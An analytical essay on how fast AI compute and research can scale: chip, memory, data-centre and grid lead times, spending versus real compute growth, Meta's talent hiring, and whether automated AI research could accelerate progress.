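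AI processors also need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. TSMC joins the processor and the memory into one unit in a step called advanced packaging. Between 10% and 20% of its 2026 capital budget goes to packaging, testing and related work. TSMC's finance chief said in October that demand for packaging was still strong and that the company would work with customers to provide enough of it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But memory makers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

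A data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI data centres get their electricity. Work on the grid usually takes 5 to 10 years.

| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Chips from a line with room to spare | About half a year |
| More machines in an existing chip plant | About 2 years |
| New chip plant, existing technology | 3 to 5 years |
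| New chip plant, new technology | 5 to 7 years, including development |
| More memory | Tight supply into 2028 or later |
| Data centre building | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Large power plant | 2 to 3 years (2 to 6 in the past) |
| Grid connection | 2 to 10 years, depending on the region |

A developer can order chips, apply for a grid connection and start building in the same month, so the total time depends on the slowest step rather than the sum of all the steps. Developers can also apply for permits before they have raised all the money. Some steps can't overlap. TSMC needs both processors and memory before it can package them, and nobody can test a cluster before it has power. But large sites open one building at a time, so the first chips can start running long before the last ones arrive.

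Suppose a developer signs contracts at the end of 2026 for a very large site near Dallas. The chips take half a year, the building two years and the grid connection 2.5 years. If all three proceed at the same time, the cluster starts work in mid-2029. If they had to be done one after another, it would start at the end of 2031. In Virginia, where a grid connection takes about seven years, the same site would open at the end of 2033, or around 2029 if the developer built its own power plant. If the order were large enough to need a new chip plant, the Dallas cluster would not be complete until between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

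### What limits supply in late 2026

Chips and memory are the main limit for companies that already have data centres under way. In April 2026, Wei called supply "very tight" even though TSMC was bringing in machines as early as it could (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Six months later, he said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai).

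TSMC has also checked whether its customers can use the chips they order. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the October call, the company sent its own teams to look at the construction and power supply of American data centres. Wei said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. He has a reason to reassure investors, but also a reason to check carefully, since TSMC would be left with unused plants if its customers were wrong.

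Other evidence is less encouraging. Data Center Watch counted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, that stalled or ran late in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Vietnamese news article *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã* in Kiến Thức. In the same quarter, the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because builders spread a project's cost over several years. Delays on that scale could easily occur even if the sites TSMC visited are progressing well.

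Memory seems to be scarcer than processors. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and manufacturers also use it to make HBM. DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while their shipments rose only about 4%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by TechRadar. The 4% may be the change from the previous quarter or from the previous year, but even four quarters in a row at 4% would add only 17%. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 to $48.

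A fivefold rise in memory prices did not quickly increase output. Instead, memory makers sold more of their existing output to data centres. Shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20%, so AI's growth has partly displaced other products. Some large new memory plants will not add much output until 2027 or 2028, according to Kiến Thức.

To raise output before its new plants open, TSMC is converting machines that made 5-nanometre chips to make the more advanced 3-nanometre chips, and it is getting more output from existing plants. TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a technology once that technology reached its planned size, but it has now broken that habit. Its new 3-nanometre plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan will start volume production between early 2027 and 2028.

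### Suppliers have to believe the forecast too

Chipmakers decide how much to build years before they sell the chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* reports that when an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether AI demand was real, he answered, "I am also very nervous about it." TSMC was planning to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and Wei said careless investment would be a disaster for the company.

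TSMC has raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025, while capital spending at the five big cloud companies is on course to nearly double. Most of the new plants that TSMC is paying for in 2026 will not reach full output until the end of the decade, so the supply of chips in 2026 and 2027 depends largely on how much demand the company expected several years ago.

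Chip supply can therefore lag even after developers and investors recognise AI's value. Chipmakers may recognise it later, or they may recognise it and still wait, because an empty plant costs them more than a lost order. In the second case, greater recognition by investors does little for supply until they offer to share the risk. Customers now do this by committing money in advance. Large technology companies have promised suppliers nearly $2 trillion for AI hardware and memory, including $811 billion from Google, according to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026).

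That total is more than two and a half times what the five big cloud companies will spend on all capital projects in 2026, according to the forecast Wachter and Wachter use. It gives suppliers a reason to build, but it also means a government or company that recognizes AI's value in 2027 would find much of the next few years' output already sold.

### Power depends on where the data centre is

The wait for a grid connection varies far more than construction time. Song and colleagues compare major data-centre regions by the time from planning a site to connecting it.

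| Region | Lead time (years) | Capacity in operation (MW) | Capacity planned (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 2 | 750 | 998 |
| Dallas | 2.5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Sydney | 3 | 750 | 1,102 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Virginia | 7 | 11,300 | 37,500 |
| London | 7 | 1,290 | 1,300 |
| Tokyo | 10 | 1,200 | 1,705 |
| Amsterdam | 10 | 850 | 250 |

xAI's first Colossus data centre needed about 300 MW, according to Epoch AI. Ten times that would exceed the capacity of all the data centres operating in the Dallas region. Developers there have planned more than five times the present capacity, so the region's short lead time may not last.

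Building the grid is slow partly because equipment is scarce. Average delivery times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Queues for grid connections add to the delay. Grid operators traditionally handled applications in the order they arrived, so companies applied early for sites they might never build. Britain, Germany and Texas now give priority to projects that are ready to start. Operators in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had paused new connections when Song and colleagues finished their review.

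Developers who bring their own power can sometimes avoid the queue. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, published plans in January 2026 to connect customers faster if they build their own generation. It also plans to connect some large customers before it has finished upgrading the grid, if they accept cuts when power is short. Ireland has gone further and now requires large data centres to have power plants on or near the site. Epoch AI expects building a plant to take two to three years, which is much shorter than a seven-year wait for a grid connection.

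Existing grids may also have more spare capacity than the queues for connections suggest. Operators usually check whether they could supply a new customer at full power on the busiest day of the year. An analysis cited by Song and colleagues found that the American grid could take 76,000 MW of new demand, about 10% of its present peak, if the new customers could cut their use slightly at the busiest times. That would be enough for about 250 data centres the size of the first Colossus, though they would still need chips and local connections strong enough to carry the power.

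### Longer waits at larger scale

Epoch AI arranges lead times by how much one developer has invested in compute. At each level, the developer meets a new constraint.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
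| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI uses these figures to derive its rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. The table roughly fits the rule, since the four tenfold increases in investment from $30 million to $300 billion add four to five years to the wait. The wait grows faster at the top, by about a year and a half for each tenfold increase between the $3 billion data centre and the $300 billion chip plant. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch AI uses eight months for each tenfold increase and says that four months is plausible, so the rule is quite uncertain.

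The forecast date of a trillion-dollar cluster depends on how these waits add up. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, an increase of about 1.8 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude added only one year of delay, the cluster would arrive in 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI forecasts about 2035 because it assumes the delays accumulate as investment grows.

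OpenAI's spending showed no sign of this slowdown by 2026. Epoch AI based its 2.2-fold figure on the company's compute spending, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, almost four times the mid-2025 figure. Its stock of compute also grew about fourfold during 2025, but may grow more slowly this year because part of the extra spending will go on higher prices.

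Newer evidence on lead times mostly agrees with Epoch AI. Wei gives three to five years for a chip plant, close to the four to five in Epoch AI's table, and the building times in Song and colleagues are similar. The main difference is that the table includes power plants but not grid connections, which can take longer than anything it lists. A developer that needs a grid connection in Virginia would face a seven-year wait at an investment of a few billion dollars, far below the scale at which it would need its own chip plant.

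The table also assumes one developer at a time, but TSMC has to supply all of them, so the industry as a whole reaches the bottom row earlier than any single company does. In the second quarter of 2026, the five largest cloud operators were together spending on property and equipment at a rate of $300 billion every five months. TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction by October, and it plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

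### How much urgency helps

xAI's Colossus is the best-known case of a company building a cluster faster than usual. xAI first tried to train Grok 3 on chips rented from Oracle, then decided it would be faster to build its own cluster, and finished one with over 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 122 days.

xAI saved time by skipping steps. It put the cluster in a disused factory in Memphis instead of a new building, and it brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power at first. It also bought chips that TSMC and Nvidia were already producing for the whole market. Those 122 days don't include the time needed to build a chip plant or a large new power line. xAI got a bigger share of existing supply sooner, which helped xAI but did little to increase the total.

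This kind of speed can be repeated at a larger scale. Colossus 2 has about 7.5 times as much compute as the first Colossus had in February 2025, and xAI filled it in less than two years, no longer than Epoch AI would expect for a very large site. But much of the increase came from better chips, each of which does the work of several H100s, so xAI did not need 7.5 times as many chips.

Other developers are slower. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a cluster of more than 1,500 MW, in late 2029 or 2030, which Epoch AI counts as a lead time of four to five years. Crusoe, a data-centre company, planned to reach 1,200 MW in Abilene, Texas, about two years after construction began. Both sites are huge, so the difference shows how much lead time depends on the location, the power supply and how early the builders started.

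Urgency has less effect on chip plants. In April TSMC planned to start volume production at its second Arizona plant in the second half of 2027. By October it had narrowed this to the third quarter, a gain of a few months at most. It also announced another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, much less than the two to three years Wei describes as usual. TSMC already has plants on that site and knows the technology well, and it may have started work before the announcement.

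Memory makers had the strongest incentive to increase output, since prices had risen fivefold, but they still shipped little more. Grid operators respond even less to price, because an applicant usually cannot pay to have a new power line built in a third of the time. A government could shorten some waits by simplifying permits or giving data centres priority over other users, but neither measure would produce more transformers in the first year.

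### Testing Davidson's estimate of chip output

Davidson had to guess how fast the world could expand chip production after wake-up. His central figure of 22% is a continuous rate, which means 25% more chips each year. He got it by averaging the middle of three rough ranges. *Takeoff speeds report* gives them as follows:

| Evidence | What Davidson found | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | Growth of 14% a year from 2011 to 2021, and 29% from 2019 to 2021 | 15–30% |
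| Weapons production in the Second World War | Growth mostly between 20% and 45%, and up to 80% in the United States | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip plant | 2 to 5 years, which gives 14–35% if the number of plants doubles in that time | 10–25% |

The midpoints of the three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%. Davidson lowered the wartime range because chips have a far more complicated supply chain than weapons, and because factories that made other goods could switch to weapons but not to advanced chips. He thought it was aggressive to assume that the number of plants could double in the time it takes to build one. He would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. At 40%, output would double in less than 21 months.

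TSMC's revenue was about $76 billion in 2022. Its results for the first three quarters of 2026 and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $176 billion. That is an average rise of 23% a year, close to Davidson's 25%, although TSMC makes only some of the world's chips.

TSMC's growth is accelerating sharply. Its revenue grew about 17% a year from 2022 to 2025, and the company expects 44% growth in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. In the continuous rates Davidson uses, 44% becomes 36%, just inside his upper limit. Fourth-quarter revenue is forecast to be 58% higher than a year earlier, a continuous rate of 46%, which is above that limit. TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly capacity for its newest 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

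Davidson wanted to count chips and ignore price rises, but TSMC's revenue also grows when it charges desperate customers more. Newer technologies also cost more per wafer, the disc of silicon that chips are cut from. Some of the 44% must therefore come from higher prices and a more expensive mix of products, though TSMC does not say how much. Growth in memory shipments, between 4% and 17% a year, is well below Davidson's central figure.

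Installed AI compute grew much faster than any of these, about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. On Davidson's numbers, 22% more chips and 25% better chips would together have produced only about 1.6-fold growth. Much of the difference comes from manufacturers switching to AI chips from other products, which Davidson expected and deliberately left out of the 22%. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose by about $10 billion, roughly nine tenths of the company's total revenue growth.

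Manufacturers can switch only so much capacity to AI chips. High-performance computing already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue, so even if the company stopped making chips for phones, cars and everything else, it could expand this category by only about half without new capacity. AI chips have somewhat more room to grow because the category also includes ordinary processors. Once manufacturers have used that room, AI chip production can't grow much faster than chip production as a whole, and Davidson's 22% becomes a better guide to the growth of AI compute than it has been so far.

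### How much of the spending bought more compute

When spending rises faster than supply, buyers pay higher prices for roughly what they would have received anyway. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that capital spending by major cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026, and that memory will account for 47% of the total. The 98% matches the increase that Wachter and Wachter use, from $381 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026, so one can combine the two estimates to see how much of the increase went on higher memory prices. If M is the amount that companies spend on memory and p is the number of times by which its price has risen, the extra cost due to price is

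M × (1 − 1/p)

With M at 47% of $755 billion, or about $355 billion, the answer depends on the average price rise.

| Average rise in memory prices, 2025 to 2026 | Extra cost due to price | Share of the increase in total spending | Growth in total spending at 2025 memory prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $177 billion | 47% | 52% |
| 3 times | $237 billion | 63% | 36% |
| 4 times | $266 billion | 71% | 28% |

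Higher memory prices may account for about half to 70% of the increase in spending. A threefold price rise is a reasonable middle guess. DRAM revenue was 3.6 times its year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.7 times in the third, with little growth in shipments, but large cloud companies probably paid less than the market price. *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, says that long-term contracts with price caps cover nearly half of memory purchases.

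The calculation is uncertain because TrendForce may count different companies from Wachter and Wachter, and because part of the memory arrives inside Nvidia's chips, whose prices depend on more than memory. It also leaves out price rises for other things, such as labour and electrical equipment. If it is roughly right, real spending grew by between a quarter and a half in 2026, although nominal spending nearly doubled.

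Nvidia's share of cloud spending also fell, though this is weaker evidence. Chen (2026), in *Chart*, reports that the five largest cloud operators spent 87% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that 26.8% of their spending went to Nvidia, down from 33.2% three quarters before. At the older share, Nvidia would have received about $60 billion instead of $49 billion. Higher memory prices probably explain part of the fall, but Google and Amazon also use more of their own chips, and some of the money goes to buildings and power.

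TrendForce forecasts that cloud companies' spending will rise another 50% in 2027 and that memory will account for 68% of it. The amount left for everything else would fall by about 9%. If memory makers expand faster than TrendForce expects, memory's share will be lower. But a forecast like this makes it hard to judge from announced budgets how much compute companies will get.

Compute can still grow faster than real spending, because each new generation of chips does more for the same money. That is how the world's installed AI compute could more than double in a year when real spending rose by perhaps a third. Spending growth overstates compute growth only in some years, because in a normal year, when prices are stable or falling, a dollar buys more compute than it did the year before.

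### Anthropic's shortage

Anthropic's customers recognized AI's value faster than the company expected. The French technology site Clubic reported in May 2026 that, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold.

An 80-fold annual rate means usage tripled in three months, while capacity growing tenfold a year would have reached only 1.8 times its starting level. If Anthropic's capacity for serving customers was full at the start of the quarter, the planned expansion would have covered about 60% of usage at the end. Anthropic did serve the extra usage, so in that case it must have found more capacity, perhaps by running its models more efficiently or taking chips from research. Usage counts only the requests a company answers, so demand may have been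 higher.

Renting from xAI could not have closed the gap by itself. The Colossus 1 data centre holds about a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If half of Anthropic's chips were serving customers, as at OpenAI, using all of Colossus 1 for the same purpose would have raised its capacity for customers from 1.8 to about 2.3 times the earlier level, still well below the threefold rise in usage.

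An AI company that doesn't have enough chips to meet demand can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses or give customers chips that its researchers need. TSMC also has to choose among the companies that want its chips, though Wei told investors in April that it did not pick favourites. Higher prices and tighter limits slow the spread of AI, while moving chips away from research slows work on the next model. A surge in demand can therefore slow frontier progress for a while, even as the added revenue pays for chips that will arrive a year or more later.

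## How fast money turns into researchers and results

A developer with plenty of chips still needs people who know how to use them. Few companies have trained frontier models, so few people have experience doing it, and most of those people already have jobs. A latecomer can hire beginners and wait for them to learn, or pay experienced researchers to leave a rival. Davidson warns in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that newcomers may need years before they can contribute to the most advanced work, especially on chips.

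The leading developers have a similar problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that their staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company that triples its staff in a year ends it with two newcomers for every earlier employee, even if nobody leaves.

### The parallelisation penalty

A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by building a second factory like the first, but a second research team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds nothing. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes this comparison in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He adds that much research has to happen in order. Engineers who want to make a factory more productive must find, install and test improvements,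 usually over several rounds, so no number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes.

Economists call this loss the *parallelisation penalty* and usually describe it with a power law:

pace of progress = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

If λ (lambda) were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Davidson's model uses 0.7, and a lower value means more of the extra effort is wasted.

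| Researchers, compared with before | Pace if λ = 0.7 | Pace if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 6.3 times |

Having ten times as many researchers therefore makes progress about 5 times faster if λ is 0.7 and 2.5 times faster if it is 0.4. To double its pace, a company would need 2.7 times as many researchers at the higher value and 5.7 times as many at the lower one.

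The extra pace also fades, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Cunningham and colleagues start from a formula by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it gives

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

where R is research effort, A is the efficiency that researchers have reached so far, and β (beta) measures how quickly further improvements get harder. By their rough estimate, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. That fits the formula if β equals λ.

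The table shows how much better algorithms would be than without the increase if research effort suddenly became ten times what it would otherwise have been and stayed at that multiple. Effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, and the months in brackets use that rate to convert the gain into a lead in effective compute.

| λ | After one year | After two years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
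| 0.7 | 5.2 times (7 months) | 7.6 times (9 months) | 10 times (10 months) |
| 0.4 | 2.9 times (5 months) | 4.9 times (7 months) | 10 times (10 months) |

On these assumptions, even a tenfold surge never puts the developer more than about ten months ahead of the old trend, and getting far ahead takes most of a year. It also requires a tenfold increase in everything that goes into research, including compute for experiments. A developer that hires ten times as many people without buying more chips would gain less.

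### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta is the clearest case of a company trying to buy research talent quickly. In April 2025 its Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception, and Mark Zuckerberg phoned Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, a company that labels training data. Wang sent him a memo two days later. In an interview reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled that the memo's first principle was that "you don't need a lot of people" if the ones you have are good enough, and the second was to be willing to start from scratch.

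Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang joined in June to run a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The lab hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Observer's *Meta Didn’t Win Top A.I. Talent With Cash Alone* (2026). Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was losing researchers to Meta, said that Meta had offered some of them signing bonuses of up to $100 million. ARY News' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that some engineers got offers worth hundreds of millions in total. Renting a tenth of the world's AI chips for four months would cost about $12 billion, less than Meta paid for the Scale AI stake alone, although that payment also bought nearly half of a company.

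The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, ten months after Wang joined and a year after Llama 4. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). According to *Life After Llama*, it led some tests of health knowledge and image understanding but was weaker at coding and long tasks. Meta described the model as small and fast by design and said it was already working on the next model.

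Meta's later models got closer to the leader. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 when the best model had 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* (2026). Artificial Analysis keeps changing its test, so only gaps measured at the same time are worth comparing. The original Muse Spark scored 43 on the August version instead of 52.

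This shows that money can turn into a competitive model in under a year and a nearly leading one in about 16 months. But Meta was unusually well placed because it already had a very large stock of chips. Wang said on the Core Memory Podcast, as Observer reported, that plenty of compute per researcher helped attract the people he hired. Meta also kept adding chips. It spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and it trained Muse Wonder at a new data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new researchers and how much from the chips.

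The campaign also did little to increase the world's supply of experienced researchers, since Meta took many of them from the companies ahead of it. The frontier rose at almost exactly its usual pace in the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, with no visible effect from the leaders' losses or Meta's gains. If several governments and companies recognized AI's value at the same time and copied Meta, they would mostly be bidding for the same people. Pay would rise much faster than the amount of research, just as memory chip prices rose much faster than supply when cloud companies all wanted more chips.

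### Whether people or experiments limit research

Researchers test most of their ideas by training small models, which takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If a shortage of compute for experiments holds research back, late money can speed it up by buying chips. If the shortage is of good researchers, extra chips will help less because the researchers can't design enough useful experiments to fill them.

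A developer's budget suggests how much each input contributes to research. If the developer spends sensibly, buying 1% more of an input that takes a third of the research budget should raise output by about a third of 1%. Otherwise, it could get more output by moving money between inputs. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute makes up the other two thirds, and these shares hold for large changes, ten times as many researchers would make research only 2.2 times as fast (10^(1/3)), while ten times as much compute would make it 4.6 times as fast (10^(2/3)).

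But the shares may not hold for large changes. Economists often use a formula that lets one input run short:

pace = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is the amount of research labour and E the compute for experiments, each measured relative to today's level. The two weights of one half mean that labour and compute matter equally at the start. The number ρ (rho) describes how well one can replace the other. When ρ is zero, more labour always helps, though less and less. When ρ is below zero, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that if ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster. Equal weights give a similar answer of 2^5, or 32.

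| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour, same compute | Pace with unlimited labour, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Because the weights are equal, the same numbers apply to ten times the compute with the same labour. At −1, a latecomer who buys only people or only chips can never more than double its pace. To go beyond that, it has to buy both, and then research can speed up only as fast as new data centres open.

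The first two rows are almost the same for a tenfold increase, so it is hard to estimate ρ from past hiring. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate it in 2025 from how developers responded to changes in the prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, nobody has done either.

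### AI systems as researchers

The difference between the rows becomes very large if AI systems can do the research themselves. A developer could then run as many copies as its chips allow, without hiring or training anyone. Late money spent on chips would also buy researchers, ending the shortage of talent. In 2023 Davidson guessed that by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will have made AI research between 1.3 and 1.8 times faster. In his simulations, automating research cuts the time from AI that can do 20% of those tasks to AI that can do all of them by a factor of about 2.5.

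Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, go further and argue that progress could keep accelerating even if nobody installed another chip. Once AI can do all of the work of AI research, a developer can run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These researchers improve the algorithms, which lets the developer run more and better automated researchers on the same chips, and so on. The loop speeds up if software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and that this probably outpaces growth in the number of researchers.

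If they are right, AI could become far more capable within months on a fixed stock of chips. This steep rise would not depend on building new chip factories or power lines.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the same loop. In their data, one more ECI point takes about 15% more effective compute. They also estimate that each 1% of extra research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%. Each one-point gain must therefore make research about 15% more productive to produce the next one without more chips or people. If the boost is smaller, the feedback still speeds up progress, but the acceleration can't sustain itself.

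The paper's estimate of the actual gain starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineering was still close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The paper treats even this as a likely overestimate, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a separate survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

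The gap is wider if engineers' work is only part of research. With labour at a third of the total, research would become about 1.6 times faster if every engineer became four times as productive, a gain of 3% for each ECI point. Engineers would need to become eight times as productive for the pace of research to double.

However, the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year, and assume that research effort also tripled. Other estimates are higher, and each lowers the threshold, because it implies that the same research effort produced more progress.

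| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 15% |
| 4 times (Eth and Davidson) | 12% |
| 10 times (a 2026 Epoch AI estimate) | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough for AI research to feed on itself, but a 3% gain would not be enough at any of the estimates. The conclusion that this is not yet happening is therefore reasonable but not secure, and it depends heavily on how much of research Claude can speed up.

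The gain for each point also seems to be rising. Anthropic tested its models on choosing the next step in real research projects. Models from 2025 made a better choice than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI is so short of chips that it would be unlikely to make that increase if it got nothing in return, but neither figure measures how much faster the companies' research went.

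### Limits on an army of automated researchers

Eth and Davidson acknowledge two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. They think better algorithms could overcome both by letting experiments and training runs use less computing power and time, as they have in the past.

Trammell doubts that this is enough. The power law in the earlier table assumes that ten times as many researchers always speed up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred million. He thinks today's tools limit how much effort a project can absorb, and that only better ways of dividing up the work can raise that limit. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If such tools improve as fast as the number of automated researchers grows, Eth and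 Davidson's argument holds. If they improve more slowly, acceleration takes longer. If they barely improve, automation speeds up progress once, and the rate then stays constant.

Automated researchers have some advantages over people. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when they replace humans. They also won't leave to found a competitor. But many copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas.

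AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use half of the compute. If AI improves the first step until it needs almost no compute, the method becomes nearly twice as efficient, and then progress stops until someone improves the second. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Progress might accelerate sharply on those tasks while the broader abilities that customers pay for improve at their old pace.

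The last objection is that better algorithms may need bigger computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that new algorithms help far more at large scale, which suggests that a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of improvements it could use. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale only because their companies kept buying more chips. If the companies stopped, researchers might look for algorithms that work without more chips, and find them.

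Automated research could also make catching up harder. If a model one ECI point better does make research 9% more productive, a leader six points ahead gets about 1.7 times as much help from its own AI as a follower does. A follower can pay to use the leader's released models, but not the ones the leader keeps for its own researchers. Unless followers find a way around this, a late start would become more expensive as AI does more of the research.

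## What earlier surges in spending did to the frontier

Spending on AI has already surged once, so we can see how it affected the best models. The five big cloud companies are on course to spend about five times as much on capital projects in 2026 as in 2023. The table shows Wachter and Wachter's figures for this spending beside the scores of models that led Epoch AI's ECI late in each year.

| Year | Capital spending | Change on the year before | Leading model | ECI score | Points gained per year since the row above |
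|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion | about 0% | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | o1 (December) | 142.7 | 10 |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | Gemini 3 Pro (November) | 154.0 | 12 |
| 2026 | $755 billion (forecast) | 98% | GPT-6 Astra (September) | 167 | 16 |

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an estimate that private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025.

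While the cloud companies' spending grew fivefold, the pace of improvement rose by about two thirds, and part of that rise may be noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro's score between 151.5 and 158.4. If the true score were 156, the last two rates in the table would be 14.5 and 13.9 points a year, so the pace would have been roughly flat from 2025 to 2026 while spending was doubling.

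Growth in training compute did not speed up either. The largest known training run grew about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, before the surge, and about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Developers may have completed larger runs since then without publishing the figures, but a run of 10^27 FLOP in early 2026 would still leave growth since GPT-4 below fourfold a year.

Budgets had to rise quickly just to keep up this pace, because the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, training compute would probably have fallen below its old trend. Much of the new money may therefore have gone toward keeping compute on that trend.

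### Whether money or new methods sped up progress in 2024

Capability accelerated around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is roughly 90% faster. The earlier rate is less certain because scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the true earlier rate was 10 points a year, the acceleration was only 50%.

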